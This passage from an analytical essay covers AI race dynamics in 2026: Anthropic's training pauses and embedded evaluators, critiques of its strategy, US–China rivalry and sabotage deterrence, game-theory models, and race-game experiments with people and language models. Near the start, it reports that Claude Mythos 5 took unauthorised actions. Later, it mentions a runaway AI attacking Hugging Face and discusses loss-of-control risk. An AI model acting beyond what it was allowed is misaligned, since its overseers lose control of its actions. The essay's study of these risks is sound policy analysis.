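Anthropic's conduct in the second half of 2026 gives a better idea of what it will do without its rivals. Like OpenAI, it slowed down after an accident. Two incidents came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, and Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause. OpenAI had disclosed its pause first, so Anthropic was hardly setting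 an example for the others. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and could return only when their teams met certain security criteria.

In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees, which went further than any rival had gone. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other companies.

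METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling in the overall pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for much of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

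In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) adds that METR thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. The figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

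The outside review therefore produced findings that a company might prefer not to publish. But Anthropic could remove confidential material from the reports, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If so, competition limits how much evidence a careful company can give lawmakers, because the facts that best show how fast AI is advancing would also help its rivals.

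In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation and announced further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several others:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse.
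- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

These steps go beyond what Anthropic had told investors a month before. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, apart from the embedded evaluators. In the prospectus, Anthropic also described using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and warned that it would lose to its rivals without doing so.

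Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and about 12 to 23 per cent of the six- to twelve-month lead that Amodei estimates American companies have over Chinese ones. Unlike the summer pause, the delay did not follow an incident, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint.

It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking how the company used its computers before and during the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9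 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's price can't show that investors approved of the delay.

### The case against the strategy

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company and could be revised if it hindered the company.

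Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf objects that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. He argues that if they earned as much as the staff around them, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, and that if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

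METR was willing to contradict Anthropic's public report, which is some evidence against this prediction, but the redactions support Karpf's point that an invited evaluator has less power than a regulator. Karpf's and Amodei's views are closer than the title of Karpf's article suggests, because Amodei wants governments to make such access compulsory. They disagree mainly about who should write the rules, and whether a company's voluntary version is a first step towards law or a substitute for it.

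In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio challenged the recruitment argument by calling for safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Amodei wants careful researchers to choose the most careful company and tell the others why. Bengio wants them to turn down all of these companies, including Anthropic. If enough people did so, every frontier developer would be short of skilled staff, which might slow them all down. If only the most worried people left, the companies would keep going with fewer employees who might object to a hasty decision. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew public attention to the company's neglect of his team, but it also removed one of the people who had been pressing for more safety work.

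Other critics say that Anthropic only added a competitor. In the 2013 race model, going from two bitter rivals to three raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent if capability matters little and nobody knows who is ahead. That calculation assumes that the newcomer is no more careful than the rest and that its staff would otherwise have stayed out of the race, whereas Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI. Anthropic also did not start the rush of early 2023, since it held Claude back until after ChatGPT's release. This defence is weaker in 2026, when Anthropic is among the companies setting the pace.

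A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with illustrative numbers. Suppose advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. If three companies, including Anthropic, are equally likely to be first, the overall chance is about 67 per cent, so Anthropic's participation adds about 7 percentage points. But if its presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers each one's chance of success by more than 7 points, the world would be safer without it. People who agree about how careful Anthropic is can therefore still disagree about whether it should exist if they differ on how much it speeds up the race.

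Mowshowitz thinks the trade is bad. In his view, Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race for capability as well as safety, and even the best current safety practices fall far short of what superintelligent AI would require. He also cites the concession in Amodei's essay that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic could stay slightly behind, keep much of its influence and do less to speed up the field. Amodei answers that the influence would be weaker. A company in second place would also have less money for safety research and less early knowledge of new dangers, but it would not need to release the model that everyone else then tries to beat.

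## Rivalry between states, 2018 to 2026

A government can require every company on its territory to take the same precautions, but no authority can impose common precautions on governments. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined rivalry between states in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, soon after China's State Council set the goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. They identified separate dangers in talking about a race, in actually racing, and in one side winning.

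Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Leaders who think they are in one have a reason to drop safety rules and distrust offers of cooperation, and their rivals may respond in kind. An actual race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Victory could be dangerous even if the winner's AI worked perfectly, because it would concentrate power. Good information about a rival can correct a false belief in a race but can't end a real one, and making AI safer doesn't limit what a victorious government does with it.

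### How states differ from companies

In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the United States and its allies could pass laws to restrain their companies, but he found it hard to imagine two rival states slowing down significantly. He was more hopeful about narrow cooperation against AI that acts on its own, especially if strong evidence showed that the danger was close.

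States also have more to lose than companies, since a government that loses a race may fear for its country's survival rather than the failure of a business. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials with a similar attitude might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

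Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race also raises the danger of war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It could also make them misjudge each other's strength, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. Two governments might then go to war, each expecting to win. In the 2013 race model, teams that know less about capability are generally more careful, but no team in that model can attack another.

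Rivalry between states also differs from rivalry between companies in its secrecy. Companies keep trade secrets, but they also publish research and sell products that outsiders can test. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between states to increase secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks and for scientists in rival countries to work together on safety.

States may have a stronger reason to help each other in one respect, because no government benefits if a rival loses control of a very powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state could share a method of aligning AI for the same reason, as long as it did not also make the rival's AI much more capable.

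### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason for the United States to race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country could give up part of its lead to do more work on alignment. He argued that the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

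The 2013 model partly supports him. When capabilities are public, a leader with a wider margin can be more careful without being overtaken. If the United States needs six months of extra safety work, it can do that work and still finish first when it is nine months ahead, but not when it is three months ahead.

American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them can use a nine-month national lead to slow down without falling behind the others. The government would have to slow them all down together. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would want to, since it has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

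The lead may also be short. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals copy and reverse-engineer AI so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up their progress. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 scored within a few per cent of the leading American ones.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on how China responds. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe showed in 2022 that a state that is behind may gamble on an unsafe system. Rendall and colleagues add that such a state might start a preventive war, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

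In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without rushing to build superintelligence. One can therefore want the United States to stay ahead of China in chips and research and still reject the race that Aschenbrenner recommends.

### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states could prevent a rush to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the argument is that a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. The rivals are worse off either way, so they have a reason to disrupt the project, for example by cyberattack, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

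Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation. The threat would partly replace a regulator without requiring any authority above the states. A state that is behind also has an alternative to risking an unsafe system of its own.

Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how often sabotage works. Suppose a state gains 1 from a successful dash and loses 0.5 from a sabotaged one. On average, it gains from trying unless its rivals stop at least two-thirds of attempts. Rivals would have to notice the project in time, which is harder with a training run than with a missile base, and a state that feared sabotage would hide its work.

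Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres might work better, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to risk war over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In that case, the threat would become credible only when little time was left to carry it out.

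In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, threats of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts them as a strategy, and governments should try to make them less likely to cause a war. The argument gives governments good reason to prepare for sabotage but less reason to rely on it.

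### Whether China is in the same race

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. In Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view, the race to AGI was between American companies.

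Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

These findings are not independent, because the Transformer article draws largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues also cite. Public plans also would not reveal a secret project, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

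Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

A shortage of chips could explain part of the difference. In 2025 Amodei estimated that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, was about four years behind the American company Nvidia. A government with few advanced chips may concentrate on spreading AI through the economy because it lacks the computing power to race to AGI, and it might choose differently if it had more. Modest Chinese goals are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than they would be if China had as much computing power as the United States.

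China has also done some safety work. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list preparations for a national AI law, a proposed system for overseeing AI security, and a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. This work contradicts the claim that China has no interest in regulation, but it does not show how carefully companies behave. All three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scorecard got a D− or an F, partly because they disclose little.

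The two countries compete for customers, influence and military strength. In such a contest, a cheaper or more widely used product can make up for arriving later. According to the Asia Society, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese. This rivalry can still put pressure on safety, but neither side stands to win the all-or-nothing prize that makes racing so dangerous in the simplest models of a race.

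### When self-interest favours stopping

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether two states might stop racing to superintelligence out of self-interest alone. In their model, each state either races or stops. The winning state has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it stopped.

A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A loss of control is worth −*C* to both states. Racing also makes a state faster. Two equally capable states that make the same choice each win half the time, but a state that races alone wins with probability

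1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ)),

where a larger σ means that an advantage in speed matters less. With σ = 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time.

Suppose that losing is worth nothing, so *W* = 1. If both states stop, each expects 0.5. A state that races while its rival stops expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Stopping is better when *C* is above about 1.6, which means that losing control has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The formulas give these payoffs:

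| Cost of losing control, *C* | Both stop | Racing while the rival stops | Stopping while the rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both stop, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both stop |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the middle row is a stag hunt. When *C* is above about 8.9, each state prefers to stop even if its rival races.

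Another outcome is possible when one state is ahead. If its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's speed, the leader prefers to stop and its rival prefers to race when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little from the added risk, while its rival has a real chance only if it races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. It is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan because the leader's caution gives its rival a better chance of winning.

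The result depends most on *C*, which in this model can be much larger than the value of winning. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, which would make *C* = 0 here. A leader who believed that racing carried a 15 per cent risk of human extinction would probably set *C* well above 10, and would then stop racing regardless of what the rival did. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether leaders believe in the danger.

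If the winner's advantage, *W*, falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can both stop once *C* exceeds 0.8. If *W* is below about 0.4, they can both stop even when *C* is zero, because the chance of ruining their own victory is enough to deter them. *W* may be small because, according to an article for the Lowy Institute, Chinese laboratories could probably follow an American breakthrough closely, as the Soviet Union followed the United States with the atomic bomb.

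Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and find that a higher σ favours stopping. Doubling σ to 0.2 halves the threshold for *C*, from 1.6 to 0.8. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ measures luck instead. Doubt about whether anyone could build superintelligence would reduce the expected gains and losses from racing by the same proportion and leave the choice unchanged. The model also assumes that both states know who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues expect doubt about this to make stopping easier, but leave it to future work.

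"Stopping" is also milder in the model than in politics. If both states stop, one still wins and then has safe superintelligence, whereas nobody would have it under a lasting ban. If each state valued such a ban at 0.5 and a state that broke it was certain to win, *C* would have to exceed 2.3, or 4.3 if each valued the ban at 0.2.

Another favourable assumption is that the race ends once one state wins, so a state that stops alone can prevent disaster by winning safely. If the loser kept building its own system, stopping alone would offer much less protection.

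The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk and brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, *C* would have to exceed 2.9 before two equal states could both stop.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control of AI would cause. They cite opinion polls, open letters, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. However, President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to check how the team chose its evidence about public opinion and policy, though it does not affect the mathematics.

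### The race as an argument against domestic rules

Companies have cited rivalry with China to oppose American regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare describes advertisements that used the same argument to support a moratorium on state AI laws.

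OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and cited it as a reason for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Companies also use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology.

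People who argue that a rule would help China may be serving their own interests and still be right. If a rule delayed American developers by a year, and China was trying to build superintelligence and was six months behind, the United States could lose its lead. A month of compulsory testing would delay each release, but researchers could keep working on the next model in the meantime, so the delays would not necessarily add up. People who cite China against a rule should therefore estimate how much the rule would slow research.

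There is some evidence that the rhetoric affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out in 2025. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it is consistent with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race can help create one.

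### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks resumed despite this rhetoric. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the dialogue when Trump visited China in May. In early September, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported plans for the first official talks devoted entirely to AI in Trump's second term, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI.

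Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel could help during an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, when one government might mistake a runaway AI for a deliberate attack by the other.

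They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, so it was seeking common rules with China while trying to slow it down.

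The most specific commitment became public the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report is based on his spoken remarks, not a published text. Neither government had explained how the commitment would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

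Without a published explanation, each side can decide what "involved" means. An officer who approves 100 targets in ten minutes has six seconds for each, and a government could still say a human was involved. Inspectors would also struggle to tell from outside whether a weapon had waited for approval.

None of the commitments announced that autumn limited how fast either country could make its AI more capable. A researcher at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments matched their policies to their stated aims. China had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, so the United States proposed many of the topics.

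## Experiments on how people and language models behave in a race, 2026

Race models assume that competitors respond to each other in particular ways, for example by taking more risks when they are behind. Company and government records are a poor test of these assumptions, because nobody can rerun a real race with a more careful rival. In the summer of 2026, researchers published two experiments using a simple race game, one with people as players and the other with language models. Two researchers worked on both.

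### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned Han's 2019 race model into an online game. Paired strangers each played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Both choices also earned points, and each point was worth 2p.

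| Points earned in a round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Playing safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Playing unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the average race has nine rounds and nobody knows which will be the last. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 points each.

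Unsafe choices raise a player's risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who chose unsafe development in three out of nine rounds would have a 20 per cent risk. Only a player who wins or ties can have a setback.

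Over a race of average length, two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. At the two higher levels, the players would therefore do much better if both played safe, although unsafe development always earns more points in the round itself.

### The predictions that failed

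Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypotheses that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that attitudes to risk would predict unsafe play. But people played unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured before the race by asking them to choose one of six gambles, did not predict how they played.

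The researchers added the 10 per cent level later, and people played unsafe 64 per cent of the time at that level. The difference from the 60 per cent group may reflect the difference in risk, but the groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and paired players' influence on each other.

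### Following a rival

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. An exploratory analysis like this can suggest an explanation, but a new experiment would have to confirm it, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. In one of the main regressions, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.64 (p = 0.001), which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9 (e^0.64) for a participant who had just played safe and was in an average position. If such a participant had a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe after the rival played safe, the chance would be about 65 per cent after the rival played unsafe.

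The size of the effect depends on the analysis. A simpler regression gives an odds ratio of about 2.4, while the preregistered type, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, gives only 1.3 (p = 0.057). These figures don't prove that one unsafe move caused the next, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had played safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing unsafe by about 26 per cent (p = 0.048). When the researchers left each participant's first-round choice out of the calculation, the reduction was 21 per cent and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Participants who had just played unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were further ahead.

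It is hard to study how position affects risk-taking in this game because unsafe moves are faster. Players in front are often there because they have been taking risks, which can hide any tendency to become more careful when ahead.

### One race by hand

A player who is behind might still be tempted to play unsafe. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Ben played unsafe in the first round, and both have played safe since. After four rounds, Ben has gone 4.5 steps and earned 5.4 points, while Ana has gone 4 steps and earned 3.6.

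If the fifth round is the last and Ana plays safe, she loses and keeps fewer than 5 points. If she plays unsafe while Ben plays safe, they tie at 5.5 steps. She then has 56 points, including half the prize, and a 12 per cent risk of losing them because she played unsafe in one of the five rounds. On average, she ends up with 49.3 points. The table gives the average result of each combination, with Ana's points first.

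| | Ben plays safe | Ben plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana plays safe** | 4.6, 93.6 | 4.2, 81.9 |
| **Ana plays unsafe** | 49.3, 49.3 | 5.6, 81.6 |

Ana, who is behind, does better by playing unsafe whatever Ben does. Ben would rather play safe if he expected Ana to do the same, but he can see that she has reason to try to catch up, so he does better by playing unsafe too.

The same choices are best whether the maximum risk is 10 or 90 per cent, which may help explain why people responded so little to that risk. The example exaggerates the temptation because the race has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after the fifth round, so Ana would probably have other opportunities to catch up.

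### Small stakes and private risk

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful. Hill and Stein's survey experiment with structural biologists is better evidence of this because it varied how much competition the scientists expected.

The stakes were also small. A participant who had a setback lost about £2 at most in a typical race and still received a £2 fee for taking part. People might be far more careful with a company's future, and lawyers, safety staff and regulators can object to a company's hasty decisions. But executives stand to gain billions and may have spent years trying to beat a particular rival, which could make them less careful. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

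The private risk also differs from the danger of advanced AI in two ways, which have opposite effects. Players bear all the losses from their own setbacks, while a company can leave much of the harm to outsiders, so in this respect the game encourages more care than a real race would. But a setback takes almost nothing from a player who is losing, and finishing second carries no risk, whereas a company that came second would still be exposed to a worldwide disaster. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a player who stays half a step behind a rival who always plays unsafe earns about 17 points on average, compared with 7 for one who draws level.

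The experiment did not test how people respond to a shared danger. Suppose that a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings and each also lost a further sum. In the last round of their race, Ana would do better to match a safe move by Ben if that sum were above about 370 points, nearly four times the prize. If Ben played unsafe, she would still gain by playing unsafe too, however large the sum, because he would win anyway and her choice would not change the risk.

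The tendency to follow a rival is the result most likely to carry over to companies, since people also do this in many other experiments with repeated games. Following a rival can make players more careful as well as more hasty. People were more likely to play safe after a rival had done so, which is roughly what Anthropic hopes for in a race to the top. However, participants saw every move their rival made and how much risk the rival had built up. Companies can see when a rival releases a model, but often not how long the rival spent testing it.

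### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against copies of itself. Five of the seven were smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

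The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five language models with published figures. The human figures leave out the first round. The top row shows what Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts for players who tend to copy successful strategies, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed it.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
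| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

People did not behave as the evolutionary model predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer match only after they let chance play a much larger role in determining which strategies players copied. The Gemini models responded to risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly, playing unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The two small OpenAI models hardly responded to risk.

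Even a model that behaves like people on average may choose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight the program gave the five facts. For GPT-5-nano, it accounted for only 4 per cent, while the gap between the players accounted for 44 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, with 51 per cent for the rival's last move. But the program predicted people's choices only a little better than chance, so most of their behaviour remains unexplained.

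People also varied more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into 11 common patterns, people showed all 11, while the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two. The difference is less surprising given that the human sample contained 340 individuals, whereas the 60 records for each model came from one system given the same instructions each time. It might be fairer to compare each model with one person who played 30 races against themselves.

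The models' play depended heavily on their instructions, which described the executive in charge of each company as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to how they played. A model's caution in this game is therefore a poor guide to how it would act for a company that told it to win.

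It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed test on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. Larger models may do much better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether a low rate of unsafe play comes from weighing the risks or from a preference for any option called "safe".

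Two of the models also played in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. In theory, more competitors make safe play harder to sustain, but neither model's rate of unsafe play rose steadily with the number of companies. The test was weak because there were ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, and adding companies also changed the points and lengthened the instructions.

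GPT-5-nano did take more risks when it was behind. In these larger races it played unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent when leading or tied for the lead. With instructions that favoured risk, the order reversed, with unsafe play 50 per cent of the time in last place and 63 per cent when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect that position is again misleading here, because a model that often plays unsafe tends to end up in front.

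### Role-play exercises

The race game models almost nothing that governments and companies do except choosing how careful to be. Role-play exercises include more of their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In each turn, every team secretly divides its research effort among possible technologies and chooses up to two other actions, which can be almost anything. A facilitator then reveals and resolves all the choices together.

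In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, or more than 170 teams if each game had four. Teams often negotiated international agreements, and cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they report that teams commonly broke their agreements, and that no team they observed delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns, although the game allowed it.

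The result is striking, but the players knew they were in a game about a race and would not have to live with the consequences. They also came from a narrow group. The evidence is what three senior facilitators remember. They helped design the game and write the paper, and dramatic games are easier to remember than quiet ones.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that pauses in development often helped. This finding is weaker evidence than the players' choices, because dice and the facilitator's judgement decide what happens after a pause. Facilitators who believe that extra time makes AI safer will tend to run games in which it does. The exercises are more useful for finding possibilities that a simple model omits, such as a cyberattack that wrecks an agreement, than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

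RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. These exercises can show which arguments might persuade officials to act or wait. But all the participants advise the same government, so nobody plays a rival with its own reasons to keep racing.

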